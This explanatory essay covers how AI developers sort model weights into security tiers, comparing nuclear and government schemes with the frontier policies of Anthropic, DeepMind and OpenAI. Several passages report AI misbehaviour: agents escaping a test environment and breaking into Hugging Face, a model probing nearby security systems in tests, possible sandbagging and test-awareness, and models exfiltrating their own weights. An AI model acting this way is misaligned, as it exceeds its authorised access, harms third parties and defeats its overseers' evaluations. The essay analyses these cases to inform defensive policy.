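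That sounds like an argument for guarding everything, but the answer depends on how many harmless models there are. If the developer had one biology model and 20 translation models, guarding them all would waste $2.4 billion a year. Sorting would be worse only if the developer failed to spot the biology model more than 63 percent of the time. With two translation models, guarding everything would waste $240 million, and a 7 percent chance of missing the biology model would be enough to make sorting the worse choice. (This ignores the cost of the tests used for sorting, which favours guarding everything a little more.)

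So the objection is strongest for a company with few models, unreliable tests or a cluster it can extend cheaply. It is much weaker for a company with dozens of specialised models that plainly couldn't do much damage. Models whose abilities are in doubt are a separate problem, but in this example, a rule that treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad would be wrong by a wide margin.

### How older schemes sort

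Governments have used tiers for decades to protect nuclear material, computer systems and secrets. These schemes differ in how much judgement they require.

Nuclear material has the most mechanical rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out its recommendations in a document called INFCIRC/225. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, writes that this document and a related treaty have together long been considered the international standard. Categories depend on the type of material, its quantity and, for uranium-235, its enrichment, meaning the percentage of the uranium that is uranium-235. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces the figures from the IAEA's fifth revision in the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*. For material that hasn't been in a reactor, they are:

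| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | None | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched above the natural level but below 10% | None | None | At least 10 kg |

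Category I gets the strongest protection. Smaller amounts than those in Category III still need "prudent management practice", so nothing goes completely unguarded.

The categories roughly follow how useful the material would be to someone making a bomb. Two kilograms of plutonium is in Category I, but uranium enriched to less than 20 percent never is, whatever the quantity. Spent fuel can drop one category while it gives off more than one gray of radiation an hour at one metre, presumably because a thief would become seriously ill within hours of handling it. Very large AI models have a weaker barrier of the same kind, because a thief would need the hardware to run them.

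American domestic rules also cover mixtures. For one of the Category II limits, the NRC adds the grams of uranium-235 to twice the combined grams of uranium-233 and plutonium, and the total must exceed 1,000. A store with 600 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 300 grams of plutonium has a total of 1,200, which puts it in Category II, although either material alone would be in Category III. An AI developer could apply the same idea to a cluster that holds several moderately dangerous models, because a thief might steal them all in one break-in.

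The nuclear scheme has the advantage that inspectors can weigh and test the material. Developers can't directly measure the harm a model might do, so they have to rely on tests, the amount of computing used in training or someone's judgement. A thief also needs only one complete copy of a model, whereas getting more plutonium means stealing more. Extra copies still matter because each gives thieves another chance to steal the model.

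The US government sorts its computer systems into tiers by the damage a failure would cause. The FIPS 199 standard requires agencies to rate each system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability (NIST, 2006). According to Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software, "low" means that a failure would have a limited adverse effect, "moderate" a serious one, and "high" a severe or catastrophic one, which includes loss of life.

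A companion standard, FIPS 200 (NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems*), combines the three ratings into one level for the whole system. *Selecting Security Control Baselines* explains that the agency uses the highest rating, which NIST calls the high water mark. The same rule applies to the types of information in the system, so one highly sensitive type can raise the level of everything stored with it. NIST publishes a separate list of security controls for each level.

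If an AI developer used the high water mark, the translation model would move up to the biology model's tier whenever the two shared a cluster. This would be sensible if the extra protection cost $20 million and wasteful if it cost $200 million, but the rule applies regardless of cost. It can also require the wrong kind of protection. A flood-warning service that runs an open-weight model needs high availability, because people could die if it fails, but its weights don't need to be kept secret. The high water mark would still put the whole system at the high level, and the agency running it would have to adjust the standard controls to avoid paying for unnecessary secrecy. A protection tier for weights should depend only on the harm that their theft could cause.

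The American system for classified information relies most heavily on judgement. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, defines three levels by the damage that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials who have significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

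Officials nevertheless seem to classify far too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been classified. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a congressional subcommittee that as much as half of all classified information might be overclassified. Both figures are impressions, though from people who saw a great deal of classified material. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system, audited 1,353 records that agencies had withdrawn from public shelves at the National Archives. It judged that 24 percent clearly shouldn't have been withdrawn on classification grounds and another 12 percent were questionable. The audit shows that trained officials get many of these decisions wrong, although records that had already been public aren't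 a typical sample.

The usual explanation for overclassification is that an official who releases a real secret can lose their career, while one who classifies a harmless memo rarely suffers for it. Government officials who sorted AI models might likewise put them in too high a tier, and researchers would then have trouble studying models that posed little danger. A developer that sorts its own models is more likely to err toward too low a tier, because it pays for the extra security itself.

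## Sorting models by dangerous capability

AI companies currently sort their own models, mainly by dangerous capability. For each capability threshold, a developer asks who would want to steal a model that crosses it and what they could do with the model, then chooses a security level that should stop them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that most set capability thresholds.

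Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI worry about many of the same abilities, but they ask for very different protection.

### From a capability to a security level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a short reason for each of its choices. It lists "critical capability levels", each of which is the minimum capability a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

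DeepMind reasons that the theft of such a model could be very harmful because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. But the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to have the skills to steal it. A small extremist group, for example, might want a biology model but have nobody who could break into Google. DeepMind therefore recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures. These might include background checks, a team that watches for disloyal employees, and a constant search for intruders.

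In the earlier rule for upgrades, (p1 − p2) × H > C, H is the harm a theft would do, which depends largely on the model's dangerous capability. The drop in the chance of theft, p1 − p2, depends on who is likely to try to steal the model. If nobody who wants the model can get past SL2, p1 is already close to zero and moving to SL3 reduces the risk very little.

The people who steal a model's weights may not be the people who eventually misuse them. A criminal gang with no interest in biology might steal the weights to extort the developer, then publish them if the developer refused to pay. An extremist group could then download them. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, people who could never have broken into Meta had copies of its model. A developer should therefore ask who might steal the weights for any reason, and whether the thief would keep them private.

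DeepMind's extra measures partly deal with this problem. They target insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, roughly the same people RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. This overlap makes it hard to tell how far SL2+ falls short of SL3, or how much DeepMind is relying on its argument about weak thieves.

### The three policies side by side

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, with version 3.1 of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). These appear to be the latest published versions as of December 2026. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical.

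| What the model can do | Anthropic's advice to the industry | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2+ | High: security controls, no RAND level |
| Replace scarce experts in making novel chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | No separate level | Critical: no standard specified |
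| Give major help with cyberattacks | No threshold | SL2+ | High: security controls; Critical: no standard specified |
| Manipulate people in ways that cause large-scale harm | No threshold | SL2+ (exploratory) | No threshold |
| Greatly speed up AI research | Roughly SL4 if the pace of progress doubles | SL3 | High: security controls |
| Fully automate AI research | Roughly SL4 | SL4 | Critical: no standard specified |

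Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its own advice regardless of what its rivals do. For both kinds of chemical and biological threat, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. It gives central control over outside software and updates as an example of a precaution against opportunistic theft, but doesn't attach a RAND level to that row of its table.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons applies when a model can substitute for one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The potential harm is greater than in the row above, and the likely thief is more capable because such a team could also afford good hackers.

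If the biology model from the earlier example crossed this threshold, Anthropic and DeepMind would recommend very different amounts of protection for it. Anthropic would recommend roughly SL4. DeepMind has no CBRN level above the one for models that help people make known weapons, so it would still recommend SL2+. On RAND's scale, SL4 should stop attackers with a thousand times the budget of those that SL2 should stop. The extra measures in SL2+ narrow this gap, and DeepMind writes that its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum.

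In April 2026, DeepMind added a CBRN threshold at the bottom of its scale. Its new "tracked capability levels" cover models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. DeepMind doesn't recommend a particular security level for them.

### OpenAI's unfinished standard

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented new routes. For AI research, a model is High if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. This threshold is much lower than Anthropic's or DeepMind's for AI research.

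A model that reaches High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement triggers security controls. The 2025 framework left the response to Critical capability for later, which became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The practices are safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue.

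On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. The rewritten framework doesn't appear to have come out by December, so OpenAI still has no published standard for protecting a Critical model's weights from theft.

OpenAI has published some of its requirements for Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026), which identifies two dangers to guard against: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. The paper doesn't discuss theft of the weights, even though many of the safeguards it describes would protect only the hosted model. These include separate classifiers, closer monitoring of high-risk accounts, and the model's own refusals, at a rate of 91.5 percent in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

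OpenAI seems to have strengthened the protection of its weights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company began introducing "enhanced protection and encryption of model weights" for its more capable models while developing Astra. Outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was without a stated protection level or a named class of attacker.

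OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The top two cyber tiers closely match High and Critical. But the framework has only one list of weight protections, which includes encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs, so a covered model in the lowest cyber tier gets the same published protections as one in the highest. OpenAI writes that it allocates security resources according to risk, so it may protect the two models differently in practice.

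### Why cyber can rank below biology

DeepMind puts cyber and CBRN models at the same security level for nearly opposite reasons. The people who would benefit most from a CBRN model are probably not very capable of stealing one, but society would struggle to defend itself if they succeeded. A cyber model might attract well-resourced states, which are very capable of stealing it, but DeepMind expects automated cyber defence and "social adaptation" to limit the damage. It concludes that higher security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation.

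This argument could justify ranking cyber below biology. If someone steals a model that finds flaws in software, the developer still has the original. Defenders can run it on the same software, find many of the same flaws and send a fix to millions of computers. Banks can add checks to large transfers, and companies can keep backups offline. Defences against a new pathogen take much longer to develop, make and distribute. Anthropic goes further than DeepMind in giving cyber a lower priority. Its table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

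The cyber models of 2026 are a serious test of the argument. OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser, and the model built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a single file. In another test, on 20 recent high-severity flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI is disclosing both to the software's maintainers. A thief with Astra could have kept the flaws secret and used them, but the same ability let OpenAI help get them fixed.

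The value of a stolen cyber model depends heavily on when it is stolen. Suppose a new model can find 200 exploitable flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it fix half of the remaining flaws each month. A thief who gets the weights on the first day has 200 flaws to choose from, while one who gets them six months later has about three, plus any in newly written code. The real numbers are unknown, but a stolen model should lose value fastest where software makers and users install fixes quickly.

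DeepMind expects defenders to respond to a theft, but they can do that only after someone notices it. Fireworks needed a month to establish that an attacker had taken partial weights from its systems. Many organisations are also slow to install fixes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window" in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. It cites insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as decades-old problems. Theft of a leading cyber model would shorten this window, so automated defence is partly a reason to guard the weights well while defenders catch up.

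The July attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems, though no one had told them to target the company. AI helped Hugging Face analyse the attack, but only after the break-in, and Hugging Face has far more technical skill than a typical hospital or water company.

A stolen cyber model could also help people steal other models. If a model can do much of the work of skilled hackers, a gang of ten might manage an operation that used to take 100 specialists. Security that was adequate against such a gang, including the security around biology models, would no longer be enough. DeepMind's short rationale doesn't mention this effect.

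SL2+ seems defensible for a model that mostly helps attackers carry out familiar attacks faster. It looks too low for a new model that can break into hardened systems by itself, at least for the first several months. Such a model could still rank below one that helps design new pathogens, because defenders have a better chance of catching up with cyberattacks than with new pathogens.

### Why AI research ranks highest

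A thief could use a model that automates AI research to build better models, including ones with the other dangerous abilities, so the harm from the theft would include harm from those later models. DeepMind warns that someone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly move far beyond DeepMind's other thresholds.

The need for computing power also changes who is likely to steal a model. A small extremist group without a data centre couldn't do much with an automated researcher. Governments and large rivals would benefit most from stealing this kind of model, and they are also the most able to get past good security. This is the reverse of DeepMind's reasoning about CBRN.

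DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. It recommends only SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress. DeepMind expects this speedup to come from a system of models and workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit. That is plausible, though a rival AI company would already have many of the other parts of such a system.

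DeepMind's acceleration threshold covers a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", but the effect on the rate of progress might take months to measure. RAND's target for introducing its SL3 controls is another six to twelve months. A company that waited for proof before starting could therefore leave the weights at SL2+ for a year or more after they became valuable. DeepMind tries to avoid this delay with "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

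Anthropic has a more precise threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling here means reaching twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without significant AI help.

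Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is equivalent to training at 9 times the scale. Doubling the pace would therefore mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, in one year. A model that made progress 50 percent faster would raise the yearly gain from 9 to 9^1.5, or 27 times. That is below Anthropic's threshold, but DeepMind might well call it a substantial acceleration and recommend SL3.

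A model could be extremely useful to a rival long before it reached the threshold at which Anthropic advises SL4. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. Without an earlier threshold, developers have to raise security a long way all at once, and the measures in SL4 take a long time to prepare.

### Anthropic's earlier levels

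Until February 2026, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with standards for security and deployment. A model that crossed certain capability thresholds had to move from ASL-2 to ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most employees. It also covered state hackers who used broad, untargeted methods, but not state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic.

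In October 2024, Anthropic planned to end permanent, high-level access to the weights. Staff would get temporary access only after giving a reason, using a hardware security key, and getting another employee's approval. The company also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic (2026) still lists these plans alongside the changes the company has made to the policy.

One of those changes, on May 14, 2025, narrowed the set of insiders that ASL-3 had to stop. Previously the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves or for someone else. Anthropic called this a minor revision and made it days before first applying ASL-3 to a model.

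The change matters in realistic cases, such as when a foreign agency blackmails an engineer with no special hacking skill into copying the weights. The old wording could be read as requiring ASL-3 to stop this engineer, but the new wording couldn't. RAND designed SL3 with insiders in mind, so ASL-3 and SL3 were different standards despite their matching numbers. Excluding such insiders may be more honest than making a promise the company can't keep, but they are among the people best placed to steal a model.

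Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the ASL scheme with the current table of thresholds in February 2026, although Anthropic still calls its existing measures "ASL-3 protections". The new advice on insiders is much stricter for the most capable models. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should show that no malicious insider, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, could use its models to help cause a catastrophe.

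### How precise and checkable the rules are

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of OpenAI's 2025 policy, found the security controls impossible to grade. The framework lists principles, such as multi-factor authentication and giving each person only the access they need, that a company could follow at SL2 or at SL4. The critic wanted OpenAI to state which attackers it planned to stop and to publish evidence, such as a report that skilled testers had tried a certain attack and failed.

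The same critic found some capability thresholds vague. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, but the framework doesn't specify how many novices would have to succeed. If 10,000 people tried, the threshold could require one success or 10,000. The expected harm could differ by a factor of thousands between these two readings, and so could the amount worth spending on security.

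DeepMind's policy is harder to check than its use of RAND's numbers suggests. DeepMind says it adopts the goals of RAND's levels, not the specific measures. That is reasonable, since RAND's 2024 measures aren't a standard, but an auditor would have to judge whether DeepMind's own measures achieved the goal. DeepMind can also accept a lower level if it considers that security adequate, for example because similar models elsewhere have the same protection.

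*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, supports the move from SL2 to SL2+ and the new tracked levels. It mainly criticizes the framework for its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The move to SL2+ addresses part of Nevo's earlier criticism of SL2, but Google DeepMind still decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its security is good enough.

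Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should eventually judge the arguments. For now, Anthropic requires a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reaching the novel-weapons threshold wouldn't automatically trigger a review, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for one.

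A rule would be easier to check if it named the tests, the score that triggers an upgrade, the security standard and the deadline for meeting it. Anthropic objects that AI is changing too fast to specify the right tests and safeguards far in advance. That is a fair objection to keeping the same tests for years, but a developer could revise them every six months and still state in advance what result would move its next model to a higher tier. Auditors could already check security against RAND's SL3 controls.

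### Should a model's own tendencies count?

A model might help a thief steal its weights, or it might copy them out of the company on its own. A capable model would do this only if it also had some tendency to act against its developer, so a developer might treat that tendency as another reason for stronger protection.

The idea is more plausible than it was a few years ago. In the Hugging Face attack, agents crossed boundaries without being told to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. It also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will examine whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether existing safeguards would catch them.

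The companies already consider this danger, but they don't use it to set a RAND level. Anthropic has a threshold for models with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage. It recommends restricting and monitoring these models and looking for evidence of deceptive tendencies. DeepMind has a tracked level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it can't rule out the models seriously undermining human control. It notes that weight security also helps prevent a model from copying out its own weights, though RAND didn't design its levels for that.

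A model's tendencies affect the chance of a theft more than the harm it would do, because a thief can retrain the model. The earlier biology model had a 2 percent yearly chance of theft and $50 billion of potential harm. If its tendency to help intruders added one percentage point to that chance, the expected harm would rise by $500 million a year. An upgrade that removed the extra risk for $200 million would be well worth buying.

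The right upgrade might not be the next RAND level, though. A model already runs on machines that hold its weights, so it is more like an employee with unusual access than an outside hacker. Limits on outgoing data, separate networks and monitoring of the model's actions would do more to stop it from escaping than fences and guards. OpenAI now cuts its research clusters off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This isolation should also make the weights harder for people to steal.

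Good behaviour shouldn't move a model to a lower tier. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into nearby security systems in 56 percent of runs that simulated a hacking benchmark, while Astra never did. The tests were artificial and ran without the usual safeguards. If OpenAI sorted the two models by this behaviour alone, Astra would get weaker protection than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra is much better at hacking.

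Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. A model that attacks its surroundings has shown that it can and sometimes will, while one that behaves well may be trustworthy or may have recognised the test. One critic of OpenAI's framework doubts that behavioural tests can distinguish the two. A developer can therefore reasonably add protection after a bad result, but a good result alone doesn't justify removing it.

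## Placing a model when its capabilities are uncertain

No test directly measures whether a model would let someone make a biological weapon. Developers infer it from indirect evidence, which can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A tiering scheme therefore needs a rule for placing models whose capabilities are uncertain. It also has to allow for the months it takes to build better security.

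### How developers look for dangerous abilities

Automated tests are the cheapest evidence to gather. The developer gives a model hundreds of tasks with known answers, and software marks the results. A model can score too well if the answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company suspected contamination, so it built the newer test on 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

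More often, the worry is that a model scores below its real ability. Testers try to prevent this through elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The number of attempts matters because a thief who has the weights can keep trying. If a model finds a working attack in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt will miss the ability 90 percent of the time, but 20 attempts will miss it only 12 percent of the time.

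Trained refusals can also hide a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) therefore committed the company to testing models without their safety training, and to accounting for the fine-tuning, extra software and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. The newer models' scores on one set of biology tests fell slightly, and thezvi worries about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). A small drop is weak evidence of that, but a developer that knows its model can spot tests should trust a low score less.

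In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get something dangerous out of the model. Success is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, especially in cybersecurity, where an attack either works or doesn't. OpenAI's experts watched Astra combine several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. Failure shows much less, because a thief might have more time or better ideas. Experts also bring their own skill, so a weapon designer's success with a model doesn't show that a biology graduate would succeed.

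Human uplift trials come closest to measuring what most biological thresholds describe. The developer gives two groups the same task, lets only one use the model, and compares the results. In a 2025 Anthropic trial of Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. But a good written plan doesn't show that its writer could carry it out, and volunteers may not try as hard as someone who wants to kill people.

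Small trials are also noisy. Suppose each group has ten people, and everyone has a 30 percent chance of success with or without the model. The group with the model will still have at least two more successes than the other group about 23 percent of the time. A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but it takes longer, and the developer may have a stronger model before the results are in.

### The break-even probability

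A developer that doesn't know whether a biology model is dangerous must decide how sure it should be before paying for more protection. With the same invented figures as before, a theft would do $50 billion of harm if the model is dangerous and none if it's harmless. An upgrade would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 2 percent.

The upgrade costs $200 million a year, and the developer wastes all of it if the model is harmless. If the model is dangerous, the upgrade prevents $4 billion of expected harm a year, so going without it means a net loss of $3.8 billion. Let q be the chance that the model is dangerous. In billions of dollars, the higher tier is the better choice when

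q × 3.8 > (1 − q) × 0.2

This gives q > 0.2 / 4, or 5 percent. In the notation of the earlier upgrade rule, the break-even probability is C / ((p1 − p2) × H). The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Harm prevented each year if the model is dangerous | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $4 billion | 5% |
| A theft would do $500 billion of harm | $40 billion | 0.5% |
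| A theft would do $10 billion of harm | $800 million | 25% |
| The upgrade costs $1 billion a year | $4 billion | 25% |
| A secure cluster already exists, so the upgrade costs $20 million | $4 billion | 0.5% |
| The upgrade cuts the chance of theft only to 8% | $1 billion | 20% |
| The developer counts only the $1 billion of harm that falls on itself | $80 million | None: the upgrade never pays |

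Nobody knows the harm from a theft to within a factor of ten, so the break-even probability is just as uncertain, and a developer shouldn't treat 5 percent as a standard. But the upgrade is worth buying for a potentially catastrophic model well before the developer thinks the model is probably dangerous, unless the upgrade is very expensive or barely works.

Better elicitation also makes a passed test stronger evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and the developer's tests catch 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and 60 of those would pass, along with 760 harmless ones. A model that passed would still have a 7 percent chance of being dangerous (60 out of 820), so it should go in the higher tier. If better elicitation raised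 the catch rate to 90 percent, that chance would fall below 3 percent, and the model should go in the lower tier.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was safe enough for the lower tier. It had to identify the most likely ways people could cause a catastrophe with the model, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that determined researchers couldn't draw those skills out, and forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If the company couldn't show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", move the model up to ASL-3, and check whether the model needed ASL-4.

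This is the right place for the burden of proof when missing a dangerous model does far more harm than overprotecting a harmless one. But the policy didn't define "unlikely" to reach the threshold as a probability. A cutoff of 20 percent would have been too lax for the biology model in the example, while a cutoff of one in a thousand would have led Anthropic to overprotect many models. Anthropic expected some overprotection. It warned that there might be a substantial period when it couldn't rule out the risk from a model that wasn't demonstrably close to a threshold, and that it would choose the stronger safeguards in that case.

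The default also wouldn't have worked one level up. In May 2025 Anthropic hadn't yet specified ASL-4, so it would have had no finished standard to apply if it had been unable to rule out that a model had reached the next threshold.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic instead relies on the kind of "strong argument" it asks other developers to make, and promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any thresholds, and why the benefits justify going ahead. The policy has no rule that automatically moves a model up a tier when the evidence is inconclusive.

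The main advantage of an argument is that it can use evidence nobody specified in advance. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 because they might miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It has since had trouble even defining its AI research threshold. In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

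But a long argument can leave outsiders unsure what would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, builds its case on misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) from eight main claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists ways the case could fail, including that abilities could change suddenly as models grow and that models could be more aware of testing than Anthropic believes. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the 186-page report raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" after recent security incidents. The policy doesn't set a different security level for each rating, so readers can learn little from the change about how Anthropic should guard the weights.

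A better rule might combine the two policies. The developer could use any evidence it had to argue for the lower tier, but the model would go into the higher tier unless that evidence showed that the chance of danger was below a stated figure. The figure could be lower for models that could do more harm.

### Placements made in doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect. It could no longer show as clearly as it had for earlier models that Opus 4 was below the biological weapons threshold, though it hadn't concluded that the model had crossed it. On the same day, it released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2. The old rule worked as intended, because doubt about Opus 4 raised the tier of that model only.

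On July 17, 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other software. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had already described its plans for stronger safeguards and security in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

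On February 5, 2026, OpenAI for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity: GPT-5.3-Codex, which is built for programming. The company again called this a precaution and didn't claim to have proof that the model had reached that level.

Five days later, Anthropic reached the opposite decision about Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that the model did not meet the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

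Part of the difficulty came from the test. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached the threshold by showing that it couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model can do those tasks, the developer has to judge how much of a junior researcher's job it still can't do, and colleagues can easily disagree about that.

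Whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold made little difference to how its weights were protected. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced for Opus 4. It also required a written case that the model wouldn't do serious harm by pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Meeting the requirements would have taken little extra work, so the break-even probability was very low, and it would have been simpler to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

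OpenAI's Astra is the best example of a developer changing a model's placement as evidence came in. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity, based on expert opinion and tests from the previous few days. While still uncertain, it tightened the protection of Astra's weights and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

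The 25 days of precaution delayed work and raised computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18. From August 7, the company also monitored all use of Astra with tools, which it estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work covered. Some of this delay and expense would have been unnecessary if Astra had turned out to be only High, but waiting until September would have left a Critical model under weaker protection for those weeks.

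Later results make the verdict more believable. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a related model for security work, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity and began releasing fixes. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because an outside organisation examined the flaws.

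### Security takes longer than a test

A model's abilities can change during training, and its weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. OpenAI's 2025 framework only partly addresses this. High models need safeguards only by the time they are deployed, while Critical models also need them during development. Waiting until deployment makes sense for safeguards against misuse by customers, since a model has no customers before release, but not for safeguards against theft.

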